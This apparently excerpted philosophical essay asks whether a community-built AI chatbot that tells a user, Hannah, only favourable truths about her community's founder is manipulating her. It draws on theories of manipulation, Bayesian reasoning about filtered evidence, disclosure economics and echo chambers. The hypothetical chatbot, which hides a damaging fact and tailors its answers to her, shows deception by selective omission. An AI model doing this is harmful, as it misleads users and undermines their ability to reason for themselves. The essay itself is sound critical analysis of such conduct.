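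Breakey's second ground is epistemic autonomy. He says respecting it means engaging with a person's ability to reason, including by thinking things through with her and being willing to learn from her. The apologist uses Hannah's ability to reason without trusting it, by anticipating what she would conclude if she heard about the farm and leading her to a different conclusion without her noticing. If she does have a habit of drawing large conclusions from single incidents, nobody has helped her with it. The elders have also made sure that they won't learn from her. She might, for example, have remembered her grandmother saying that the founder had promised that farm to the family who worked it.

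The argument from personal autonomy would apply even if Hannah reasoned badly and the elders reasoned very well. Each person's reason is for running her own life, so reasoning better than Hannah doesn't entitle anyone to run her life. If the apologist has steered her beliefs about the founder, her decision to stay in the valley is less fully her own. Breakey adds that choosing what to learn, how, and from whom is itself an important part of running one's own life.

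A clear label would deal with much of the complaint about consent. It would do less for epistemic autonomy, because the elders would still be acting on a low opinion of Hannah's reasoning, and she would still not know about the farm. So a labelled apologist could fall outside Breakey's definition and still raise some of the concerns behind it.

### Epistemic paternalism

The elders think they are doing Hannah a favour. Breakey treats rational manipulation as a special case of epistemic paternalism, and draws on two definitions of the latter. In a 1991 paper, Alvin Goldman applied the term to people who control information and use their own judgment in place of their audience's to improve what the audience believes. In a 2013 book, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij applied it to interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting her, to improve her beliefs.

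On Goldman's definition, the filter and the apologist are both epistemic paternalism if the elders are acting for the sake of Hannah's beliefs and not just to keep members. On Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, a label could matter, because if the community explained the apologist to Hannah and she chose to use it, the community has arguably consulted her.

Neither philosopher uses the term as an accusation. Ahlstrom-Vij's book defends the practice, and some of the usual examples, such as the rules that keep misleading evidence from juries, are quite popular. He argues that such interference doesn't threaten personal autonomy, because in these areas people want true beliefs only as a means to something else, like a just verdict or a safe drug. Breakey replies that whether it does depends on what the person values. A juror may only want to get the verdict right. But Hannah is trying to find out whether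 the story she grew up with is true, and it would be odd to tell her that working this out for herself matters only as a means to something else.

### Three defences of the practice

William Schrier argued in 1930 that critics of rhetoric were too strict, since people tolerate many influences that have nothing to do with reasons. Breakey's examples include jingles, perfume and attractive models in advertisements. If those are acceptable, it seems fussy to object to an argument that leaves something out. Breakey answers that people can usually anticipate a jingle, step back from it and think. But Hannah can't protect herself by thinking harder about the deeds, because the apologist has interfered with her thinking.

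Every answer selects what to include, but that doesn't by itself make it acceptable to select on purpose. A defender could argue that it does, much as people have defended nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) counters this argument with an example. Jones can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway car, but that doesn't mean he may deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

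Another defence is that Hannah is responsible for her own beliefs, and nothing stops her from looking further. Breakey thinks it's unreasonable to expect that of someone who doesn't know what she hasn't been told. A lie is still wrong when the victim could have checked it, and he thinks a deliberate omission is too. He concedes that a persuader needn't bring up evidence she knows the listener already has. The apologist can therefore leave out the tenants' complaints about rent, which Hannah has just read, but not the farm, which she hasn't read about.

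The elders would probably appeal to the importance of the truth. If the official account is true, Hannah is better off believing it, and so perhaps is everyone who depends on her. Breakey accepts that this sort of reason might justify rational manipulation in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes. But in ordinary life, he says, people don't think good results are enough to justify violating someone's consent and autonomy.

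That reply is a little hasty. Breakey compares the exceptional cases to violating one innocent person's rights to prevent a catastrophe, which seems a very high bar for not mentioning a farm. People often think a small wrong needs only a modest excuse, and Breakey doesn't show how serious this one is. But he does show that being right isn't enough. The elders would also have to explain why they couldn't have told Hannah about the farm and then argued that it matters less than she thinks. And they may be wrong. Breakey points out that people tend to overrate their own rationality, which makes them too ready to believe that others need steering.

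### Whether a talkative, personal chatbot has an excuse

Breakey allows for several situations in which people leave out evidence they know about without manipulating anyone. A speaker with ten minutes has to choose her strongest points. A book for general readers can't address every worry a reader might have. Everyone expects a lawyer or a salesperson to be one-sided. Most of these excuses don't fit an AI apologist well.

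Breakey says that lack of time stops being an excuse in long or repeated conversations. An apologist that Hannah can talk to every night for a year can hardly use that excuse. It can't tell her everything, because her patience is limited, but that's a reason to start with what she would find most important, and the farm would be near the top of the list.

The apologist can't excuse its omissions the way an author writing for a general reader could, because it has a good idea of what Hannah worries about and chooses its answers accordingly. The better it tailors those answers, the less plausible it is that the apologist left out the farm because it couldn't have known she would care.

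Breakey says that persuasion is rational manipulation only if the persuader's determination to win is at least partly hidden. An apologist that insulted Hannah would at least have put her on her guard. A polite one doesn't have that excuse, because a calm, friendly manner hides its determination well.

The remaining excuse is being a known advocate, which is a good one when the label is clear, but real labels can be ambiguous. LDSBot's notice, for example, promises both candour and a slant towards faith, so a user may not know whether to expect omissions. Breakey discusses a doctor in a similar position, whose patients expect her to argue for the treatment she recommends but also to raise anything she thinks they would want to know before agreeing to it.

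His other example is a best friend who sells cars. You might reasonably expect your friend to put the friendship first and tell you about the gearbox. An apologist that remembers Hannah's grandmother, asks how her exams went and discusses the founder for an hour in an even tone could come to seem more like the friend than the salesperson. If she last saw the label when she signed up in March, it may not give her a compelling reason to expect omissions in October.

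### Other accounts of manipulation

Breakey designed his definition for cases like this one, so it's not surprising that the apologist fits it. Philosophers who define manipulation more generally disagree about what makes an act manipulative, and their accounts treat the apologist differently.

According to *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012), the standard view in bioethics is that influencing someone with reasons is morally unproblematic as long as the speaker believes the reasons are true. Under this view, a true but selected answer is almost automatically acceptable. But Blumenthal-Barby also lists omission as a separate type of influence and says that an influence can belong to more than one type. So an answer whose content is unobjectionable can still need a defence for what it leaves out.

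#### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which covertly subverts another person's power to make decisions. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a later article by the same authors, says that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how a person decides. Hannah can see every word of the apologist's answer, but she can't see why it chose those words. If she doesn't realise that it is using what she once said about her grandmother, part of the influence is hidden from her, and would be even if the answer included the farm. This account can therefore cover tailoring, which Breakey's definition doesn't. It's less obvious that Hannah's love for her grandmother is a weakness, though it could become one when somebody else uses it to influence her.

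Critics argue that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, because nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are manipulative and everyone can see them happening. Even if they are right, the apologist could still be manipulating people, because hiding an influence could be one way to do it.

#### Trickery

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as an attempt to get someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an excessive fear. Claudia Mills gives a narrower account, in which a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. The forgiven rent is a good reason to think well of the founder. A critic could say that the argument as a whole is faulty because Hannah takes it for a complete case. But the elders think a complete case would support the same conclusion, so they aren't knowingly passing off a bad argument as a good one.

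Accounts like Mills's depend on what the manipulator believes, so they are lenient towards sincere people. Noggle points out that this causes trouble when a message has many authors, as political advertisements do. The same problem arises with AI apologists. If the elders believe the official account and the lead engineer thinks it's nonsense, it isn't clear whose opinion decides whether the answers are manipulative. Other philosophers ask whether the mental state is actually faulty. For them, the answer depends on how much the sale of the farm really counts against the official account.

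Noggle also describes a stricter standard, from the political theorist Keith Dowding. Under it, persuasion is free of manipulation if the speaker offers the reasons that convinced him and wants to learn the truth, or reach an agreement, together with the listener. The elders probably believed in the founder long before they heard about the forgiven rent, and they didn't build the apologist to learn anything. They therefore can't use Dowding's standard in their defence. But failing it doesn't prove that the apologist manipulates Hannah, because the conditions are meant to be sufficient for ruling out manipulation, not necessary.

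#### Failure to track reasons

Mills also wrote that manipulators see reasons as levers and care only whether they work. Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, points out that such a person would use a good reason whenever it worked best. He imagines planning to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and spending those months giving you sound arguments and sensible advice so that you will trust him. Each argument improves your beliefs but is also part of the manipulation. An apologist would be doing something similar if it helped Hannah honestly with her coursework so that she would later trust it about the founder.

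Another of his cases is closer to the missing farm. A medical researcher wants terminally ill patients to join a trial. He truthfully tells them that the new drug has serious side effects and extends life twice as long as the standard drug. He doesn't tell them that this means two months instead of one. He relies on the patients to reason about what he says, but leaves out the number that might change their minds.

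Gorin thinks these cases count as manipulation because the influence doesn't track reasons. An honest persuader wants you to be convinced for the right reasons, so she will normally stop if she realises her argument is unsound, even if you accept it. That suggests a test for the elders. Suppose they learned that the bank's condition explained much less than they had thought, but that mentioning it still kept doubters in the community. If they would tell the developers to keep using it, they are choosing reasons because of their effects. Gorin would call this paternalistic manipulation if they did it because they thought Hannah had good reason to stay.

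#### Indifference to revealing reasons

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence and can be completely open. The manipulator wants to affect someone but doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for the change. Klenk calls this "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" had made readers think of lazy people instead of schemers.

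This account is useful for AI because it doesn't require that anyone decided to mislead. Suppose the elders never think about the farm and just ask for a system that keeps doubters from leaving. The system tries thousands of answers and learns that those that leave out the farm work better. Nobody deliberately suppressed anything, so the case doesn't fit Breakey's definition, but it fits Klenk's very well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm and lists several ways to classify it. One could deny that manipulation requires intention, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame the designers for not taking enough care.

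#### Three apologists

Suppose three versions of the apologist give Hannah identical answers, all of which leave out the farm. The first is clearly labelled as the community's defender. The second is falsely presented as a neutral adviser. The third is labelled like the first, but its makers privately think the official account is false. None of these philosophers wrote about Hannah, so the table shows what seems to follow from applying their definitions to her case.

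| Account | Openly labelled | Posing as neutral | Labelled, but the makers don't believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational manipulation (Breakey) | No, if the label gives her a compelling reason to expect omissions | Yes | No, because the thesis isn't sincere; it may be misleading in a more ordinary way |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Not the slant, but perhaps the tailoring | Yes | Same as the openly labelled one, unless hidden motives count too |
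| Trickery (Noggle, Mills) | No, if the makers think their reasons are good and their case is fair | Yes, because she acquires a false belief about who is advising her | Yes |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Only if the makers choose answers purely because they work | Very probably | Yes, unless they think she has other good reasons to believe |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Only if the makers don't care whether the answers show her reasons | Yes, because the pose persuades her without showing her any reason | Almost certainly |

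The neutral pose does badly on every account. The openly labelled apologist is much harder to judge. On Gorin's and Klenk's accounts, whether it manipulates Hannah depends on how its makers chose what it would tell her, which she can't learn from the label or the conversation.

Even if the apologist manipulates Hannah, the manipulation may not make her less autonomous. Susser and colleagues think manipulation undermines autonomy, but *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that researchers would need empirical tests to show a loss of autonomy. Gorin describes a cafeteria manager who puts the most profitable dishes at the front of the line, where customers are more likely to pick them. He also thinks manipulation can leave autonomy intact, because the manager manipulates some customers without undermining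 anybody's autonomy.

This matters less than it might seem for the question of respect. A lie is disrespectful even if it fools nobody and the person it was aimed at loses nothing. Likewise, the elders could fail to respect Hannah's autonomy even if she sees through the apologist at once.

### The same method in defence of climate science

Many readers will suspect that the official account of the founding is false, and may dislike the apologist for that reason. We can test this by applying the same method to a different belief. Suppose Hannah's cousin Tom doubts that human activity is warming the planet, because he has read that scientists adjusted old temperature records. He asks a chatbot from a national science academy, which he takes to be a neutral reference service. It gives him true and relevant reasons for the adjustments, in terms suited to his work repairing instruments. It doesn't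 mention leaked emails in which climate scientists wrote about a "trick" and how to "hide the decline". Its makers know about the emails, and left them out because they expect Tom to misread them.

The chatbot meets all five of Breakey's conditions. These depend on whether the persuader believes the thesis, not on whether it is true. Anyone who objects to the elders' apologist but not to the academy's therefore has to explain the difference.

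In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) gives a critical but sympathetic account of his reasoning. On John's model, a layperson who believes a scientific claim relies on two premises. The first is that she should accept claims that meet scientific standards. The second is that scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation for scientists making the claim is that it meets those standards. Most climate sceptics accept the first premise and doubt the second.

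John thinks that people judge scientific institutions by a "folk philosophy of science", an idealised picture of how scientists behave. Climate scientists' emails, which became public just before a climate summit in 2009, looked terrible by that standard. Moore says that on closer inspection they showed little out of the ordinary, and certainly nothing like fraud. So openness led some people to reject a well-founded claim. John concludes that scientists should "well-lead" the public, the benevolent counterpart of misleading it. They should guide people to the best-supported beliefs, even if that means hiding uncertainties and complications.

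*Lying increases trust in science* supports part of this argument. It finds that transparency about good news increases trust in science, while transparency about bad news reduces it. But it recommends teaching people that science is fallible, so that bad news no longer shocks them.

Experts already do some well-leading. Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says that his colleagues disagree in seminars about trade agreements but leave their doubts out of public debate to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians". Moore also recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some of those doctors, presumably as sincere as the elders, feared that patients would kill themselves, but Moore says there was no evidence for this.

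Breakey replies that John hasn't explained why the ordinary duty to respect people should lapse when an expert is speaking. Lawyers are allowed to be one-sided under rules everyone can read, whereas John's scientists would have to keep their policy secret. John forbids deceiving people for purposes other than improving their beliefs. Breakey thinks the objection to such deception, that it treats people as instruments, applies just as well to deception meant to improve their beliefs. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position, for reasons to do with trust.

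Breakey doesn't expect scientists to raise every possible objection. Tom can't complain if the academy's chatbot never mentions the flat-earth theory, and someone who can't tell science from pseudoscience may feel manipulated when he hasn't been. The elders can't use this excuse for the farm, even if they call it a distraction that no sensible guide would mention, because the earth isn't flat but the founder did sell the farm. The academy can't use it for the emails either, because they are also real.

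### What difference the truth makes

It does matter that the academy is right about the climate, because Tom ends up with a true belief and may make better decisions as a result. If manipulation means causing a mental state that is actually faulty, the academy has a better defence than elders whose account is false. John's argument would also support the academy more than the elders, because they want Hannah to stay in the community as well as to believe the truth, and he doesn't allow deception to keep someone in a community.

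But people can't use the truth of a belief to decide when to answer one-sidedly, because the elders are as sure of the founding as the academy is of the climate. A rule that allows one-sided answers from people who have the truth will, in practice, allow them from anyone who sincerely thinks they have it. A defender of the academy could reply that the rule should depend on evidence that outsiders can check, which the academy has in abundance. That rule is much better, but it also makes the omission harder to justify, since people with strong evidence can usually discuss the awkward parts and still be convincing.

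Secrecy also has practical drawbacks. Moore points out that well-leading can't work if the audience knows about it, and is unlikely to work on people who are already suspicious, like Tom. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that people start to lose trust when they suspect someone is withholding information for their own good. The experts may also miss something. Moore gives the example of AIDS activists who challenged how researchers ran clinical trials without rejecting medical science. He thinks answering critics like them can lead to better research.

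Moore also notices that John, while arguing for less openness, explains convincingly why the emails weren't as damning as they looked. The academy's chatbot can give Tom the same explanation. John's argument is more persuasive for a scientist who has two minutes on the evening news and can't teach the whole audience how research works. There is far less need to hide the emails from Tom when a chatbot can talk to him for as long as he likes and tailor its explanation to what he already understands about instruments.

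## What selected answers do to a careful listener's beliefs

The apologist's answers change how confident Hannah is in the official account, whether or not they manipulate her. Someone who takes selected truths at face value can end up further from what the whole evidence supports than if she had been told nothing. This undercuts the defender's argument that adding true information could hardly leave Hannah less able to judge.

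### Twenty documents

The arithmetic uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing one's confidence in a claim when evidence arrives. It's easiest to apply with odds. Someone who thinks a claim is 50% likely gives it odds of 1 to 1, and someone who thinks it's 80% likely gives it odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of getting it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

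Suppose the letters have left Hannah 50% confident in the official account. Twenty other documents about the founding survive in scattered archives, and she depends on other people to tell her about them. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the official account if the account is true, and a 40% chance if it's false. So a supporting document multiplies her odds by 1.5, and an opposing one divides them by 1.5. Eight of the documents support the account and twelve oppose it.

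If Hannah sees all twenty documents, the eight supporting ones cancel eight of the other twelve and leave four against. Her odds become 1 ÷ 1.5⁴, or about 0.2 to 1, a probability of 16.5%. If she sees only the eight, and treats them as if they had turned up by chance, her odds become 1.5⁸, or about 25.6 to 1, a probability of 96%.

| What happens | Hannah's confidence in the account |
|---|---|
| She sees all twenty documents | 16.5% |
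| The elders block the whole subject | 50% |
| The apologist shows her the eight, and she takes them at face value | 96% |
| The elders secretly block the twelve while the eight circulate | 96% |
| The apologist shows her the eight, and she knows that there are twenty and that it has shown every favourable one | 16.5% |

So the defender's argument fails. Blocking the whole subject leaves Hannah too confident in the account, but eight true answers leave her far more overconfident. On all the evidence, the account has about a one in six chance of being true, and if it is true, the apologist has moved her closer to the truth. But an apologist for a false account could normally persuade her just as well, because eight favourable documents out of twenty is exactly the number one would expect if the account were false. A bigger archive makes the problem worse. With forty documents in the same proportions,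 reading them all would lower Hannah's confidence to about 4%, while reading only the favourable ones would raise it to 99.8%.

The apologist and the secret partial ban also have the same effect on Hannah's beliefs. She reads the same eight documents and draws the same conclusion whether a chatbot selected them or a filter removed the rest. A total ban is cruder, but it changes her beliefs less than either.

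In real cases, some documents matter more than others, several may repeat the same rumour, and a person worried about her family's history doesn't multiply odds in her head. Changing the numbers would change the percentages, but there would still be a gap between what all the evidence supports and what the favourable part supports.

### Why the speaker's way of choosing matters

The eight documents are *filtered evidence*, which an entry of that name on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, defines as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2007) describes a "clever arguer" who is paid to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If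 the buyer raises her confidence with each such sign, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe whatever he likes.

Yudkowsky's solution, in his essay as posted on Read the Sequences, is for the buyer to ask how likely a speaker who chooses his statements this way would be to tell her about the blue stamp, instead of how likely the stamp is if there's a diamond.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a coin that comes up heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything. If she picked those three flips before looking at them, the probability is about 89%. If she reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability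 is about 6%.

Hannah can protect herself in the same way. If she knows that twenty documents exist and that the apologist shows every favourable one, she can infer from seeing eight that the other twelve are unfavourable. Her confidence then returns to 16.5% without her reading those twelve. Although the apologist has given her only true, favourable evidence, she rationally believes the account less than before. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes a similar point about arguments that seem to backfire. Someone who thinks she is hearing a selection may sensibly take a weak argument as a sign that the speaker had nothing better.

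In a comment on his original post, Yudkowsky added that the buyer's confidence should rise as long as the arguer keeps producing points, then drop sharply when he stops. Suppose Hannah knows that the apologist is working through the favourable documents, and it has just shown her the eighth. So far, she knows only that at least eight of the twenty are favourable. The chance of that is 98% if the account is true and 58% if it's false, so her confidence in the account should be about 63%. If the apologist then says it has nothing more, her confidence should fall to 16.5%.

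That drop is less likely with a chatbot than with a salesman. A chatbot can describe the forgiven rent in new words or move on to the founder's kindness to widows, and it will keep answering as long as Hannah keeps asking. She will probably end most conversations herself, when she feels satisfied, so she may never encounter the silence that would have been her most useful evidence.

She also has to know how big the archive is. If it held only ten documents, eight favourable ones would leave two against, and she should be 92% confident in the account. If she thought ten and twenty documents were equally likely, her confidence should be about 45%. The apologist can therefore influence her through her estimate of the archive's size, even if it never makes a claim about it.

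Hannah would be wrong to respond by dismissing everything the apologist tells her. Yudkowsky warns that people can use "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore any evidence they dislike. Someone who already opposes a conclusion usually knows the best points on her own side, so a one-sided argument for that conclusion gives her no reason to suspect that she has missed any. A critic who had spent years in the archives would have to give the forgiven rent its full weight. Yudkowsky thinks people should beware when they are hearing an argument for the first time and from only one side, as Hannah is. He thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, because whichever side a piece of evidence favors, one of them will have a motive to bring it up. So it might help Hannah to spend an evening with the critics' chatbot.

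### When silence gives the speaker away

Economists have worked out conditions under which a speaker can't gain by leaving things out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. He can't lie about how many apples a box contains, but he can leave the box unlabelled. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100. A seller with 100 apples will say so to get a better price. Buyers can therefore assume that an unlabelled box has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak up too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Similarly, they take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Because buyers assume the worst consistent with what the seller tells them,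 he does best by telling them everything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own strategy, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, and the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

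If Hannah could reason like this, the apologist would gain nothing by leaving facts out. She would notice that it never told her the founder kept all his land for the community, and would imagine something worse than one disputed sale. The elders would then want the apologist to mention the farm so that she didn't imagine more. But the results depend on assumptions that mostly don't hold for her.

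| What the results assume | Hannah's case |
|---|---|
| The speaker can't lie | Holds, because the case stipulates it |
| Explaining and checking claims costs almost nothing | Partly holds; she can read the letters, but not easily the bank's records |
| The listener knows what the speaker wants her to think | Holds only if someone has told her what the apologist is for |
| The listener knows that the speaker has the information | Fails; she can't tell whether it has records of land sales |
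| The listener can tell when the speaker has left something out | Fails |
| The listener can take in everything the speaker knows | Fails; she has limited time and patience |
| The listener assumes the worst about anything missing | Doubtful |

Milgrom acknowledges that his basic model makes the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." People buying apples come close to this because an unlabelled box is missing only a number, so they know which question to ask. Hannah doesn't know that land sales are an issue, so the apologist's silence about the farm looks just like its silence about thousands of other things that never happened. If she thought to ask whether the founder ever sold any land, a truthful apologist would struggle to hide the sale, because even an evasive answer would tell her a lot.

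The result can fail when the listener is unsure what the speaker knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. He speaks up if he knows the product is good but keeps quiet if he knows it's bad, and buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has bad results or inconclusive ones. In this kind of model, some information always stays hidden. Hannah might likewise notice that the apologist is vague about land sales and reasonably conclude that the records are patchy.

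Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the data. The salesman then shows her the most favourable items, and she knows this but can't recover the rest. Suppose Hannah has the patience for eight documents, and the apologist will show her eight favourable ones whenever it has that many. However sceptical she is, she can conclude only that at least eight of the twenty are favourable, which leaves her belief at about 63%. Her reasoning is correct, but the selection still keeps her well away from 16.5%.

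Many people aren't sceptical enough to get even that far. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player chose whether to disclose private information to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other players to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players weren't suspicious enough about what they hadn't seen. Hannah gets no such feedback, because nobody tells her what the apologist left out.

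Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when two people start with different levels of confidence, each should expect better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view, on average. An elder who is 90% sure of the official account and hasn't looked at the archives should expect all twenty documents to raise Hannah's confidence from 50% to about 70% on average, because he thinks most of them will probably be favourable. If he still wants to restrict what she sees, he is less sure than he claims, doesn't expect her to weigh the documents properly, or wants something besides a well-founded belief.

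But the theorem applies only before anyone has looked at the evidence. Elders who have read about the farm already know that this fact will count against them, even if they are sincere. The theorem therefore supports promising openness before the elders know what is in the archives, but it gives them no reason to expect that keeping the promise will help in every case.

### Warnings about evidence still to come

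An apologist can also affect how Hannah responds to things she hasn't heard yet. Suppose it tells her that critics will bring up a farm the founder sold, but that the official account is true all the same. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this *evidential preemption*. A speaker asserts something and warns the listener that she will meet apparently contrary evidence, suggesting that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), Begby argues that such a warning can change what it is rational for her to believe later, as well as how she is likely to react. Applied to Hannah, the mechanism works as follows:

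1. Hannah is justified in believing what the apologist tells her about the founding.
2. She is therefore also justified in assuming that its view rests on a large and representative sample of the evidence.
3. The apologist warns her about the farm and indicates that the sale doesn't change the verdict.
4. This warning is just its assessment of one part of the evidence, so if she is justified in trusting its overall assessment, she is justified in accepting the warning too.
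5. When a critic tells her about the farm, she hears only what she expected to hear, and has no reason to revise her belief.

As Begby puts it in a book chapter, the warning has neutralised the later evidence. He calls the exploitative use of this technique "epistemic grooming", but thinks the technique also has good uses, because people with limited time and knowledge need help with complicated evidence. A doctor probably helps a nervous patient by telling her which alarming stories she will find online and that researchers have looked into them.

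In *Against Evidential Preemption*, a reply in *Disputatio*, Butzer (2024) agrees that these warnings often persuade people but denies that the warning itself gives them a reason to discount anything. In his first example, you ask a stranger for the time. If she says it's two o'clock but warns you that others may say four, you should trust her less than if she had just told you the time. Begby has an answer, because he thinks preemption works best on divisive subjects, where it's easy to see why others might be wrong or want to mislead you. So Butzer turns to the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. A passer-by who says the decision was wrong, and warns that others will defend it, gives you no reason to ignore the next passer-by who does. A professor of constitutional law may well give you a reason to discount a television pundit, but you would have trusted her over the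 pundit without any warning, and her warning shouldn't make you discount an equally eminent colleague.

Begby also argues from Bayes' rule that evidence moves people less when they already expect it. Butzer accepts this, but thinks a listener who is warned about the evidence should adjust her beliefs when she gets the warning. Suppose that hearing a critic describe the farm would lower an unprepared Hannah's confidence from 80% to 70%. If a reliable source warns her that critics will describe it, she has already learned most of what she would have learned from them. The warning should therefore lower her confidence to about 70% straight away, and it should stay there when the critics turn up.

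Begby's best case, from his reply to the philosopher Thomas Kelly, involves a speaker the listener has good reason to trust and a critic she knows nothing about. Without the speaker's warning, she would have taken the critic for a sincere and credible witness. Butzer thinks his own answer to Begby still works here, because the listener should trust the speaker less, though perhaps not much less, as soon as she learns that a seemingly credible person disagrees. Kelly had objected that, if preemption worked, whichever of two equally good experts reached someone first would determine what she ought to believe. Butzer considers this objection less decisive, since Begby might say that the order of evidence sometimes matters, and Begby already accepts that preemption fails when the listener knows that a coin toss decided which expert she would hear first.

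Butzer seems right about bare warnings. If the apologist only tells Hannah that critics will mention the farm, it hasn't given her any reason to think less of what they say. But if it adds that the family had agreed to the sale in writing before they protested, that is new evidence, and it should weaken the objection whether she hears it before or after the critics. Butzer's argument, however, is about what Hannah ought to do. A real listener might not lower her confidence when she hears the warning, because the apologist sounds so untroubled, and might not lower it when she hears the critics either, because she was expecting them. She would then never have taken the farm into account. Whether people do this is a question for psychologists, who study related effects in experiments on inoculation.

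The assumption that a speaker's view rests on a representative sample is also particularly doubtful in the apologist's case. The elders decided what it would defend before it answered any questions, so its confidence doesn't show how the evidence looks. If Hannah knows that, Begby's mechanism can't work. If she takes the apologist for a neutral adviser, the mechanism relies on trust the apologist hasn't earned. Even so, if the apologist warns her about the farm, she learns that it existed and can look into it, which she couldn't do if the apologist never mentioned it.

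### Leaving critics out and discrediting them

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of community that people often confuse. In an *epistemic bubble*, members' sources leave out some relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from professors of aesthetics, who would keep him up to date on opera and ballet while he missed his country's slide into fascism. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. They trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and belonging to the group requires beliefs that justify this difference in trust.

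The distinction matters because bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Exposure to the missing material can pop a bubble, since people inside it have no reason to dismiss what they hear. But it can strengthen an echo chamber, because the members expected outsiders to say such things. Nguyen thinks that someone who grew up in an echo chamber can reason well and still be led further astray, and that she may have to rebuild her beliefs almost from scratch to get out.

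Bans resemble bubbles, which Nguyen says state censorship can produce, while some apologists resemble echo chambers. If an apologist persuades Hannah that everyone behind the twelve unfavourable documents was a liar or a fool, each of those documents will have a likelihood ratio of 1 for her. She can then read all twenty documents in full and will still finish at 96%, the same as if the twelve had been secretly banned. Nobody has hidden anything from her, so a community that runs such an apologist can truthfully say that its library is open.

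The comparison is imperfect in several ways, though. The apologist in Hannah's case leaves out the farm but doesn't discredit anyone. Bubbles work by omission, so in this respect the apologist is closer to the filter than to an echo chamber. Nguyen considers personalised search results one of the most worrying sources of bubbles, because many users don't know an algorithm is filtering what they see, and few could correct for it if they did. An apologist that chooses facts to suit Hannah has much the same effect. An apologist that gave her every serious objection along with its replies would do the opposite, and might pop a bubble she had lived in since childhood.

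Bans don't fit perfectly either. A bubble is fragile only if something can get in, and the elders' filter exists to prevent that. Bans also often come with insults. If the notice on the blocked letters calls them the lies of bitter people, the ban keeps Hannah from reading the tenants and also leads her to distrust them. On the other hand, any notice shows her that something is missing, which people in a bubble usually don't realise. In the simple example, documents differ only in which side they support. If she saw twelve such notices there, and knew that the elders block a document only when it counts against the account, she would end up at 16.5%, as if she had read them all.

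Nguyen also discusses repetition, borrowing an example from Wittgenstein. Reading the same headline in many copies of a newspaper shouldn't make anyone more confident that it's true. Nor should a claim count for more because a guru's followers all repeat it after hearing it from her. If the apologist brings up the forgiven rent in ten conversations, Hannah still has only one piece of evidence. It may feel like more when each conversation approaches the rent from a new angle and she can't remember where she first heard about it.

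Distrusting outsiders can be reasonable. Begby (2022) argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that it can be rational to seek out echo chambers, especially when much of what outsiders say really is misinformation. People have to use what they already believe to decide whose judgment to rely on. If Hannah has good reason to believe the official account, she also has some reason to think that people who reject it are less reliable than people who accept it. That reason is stronger if the people who reject it also disagree with her about many other things.

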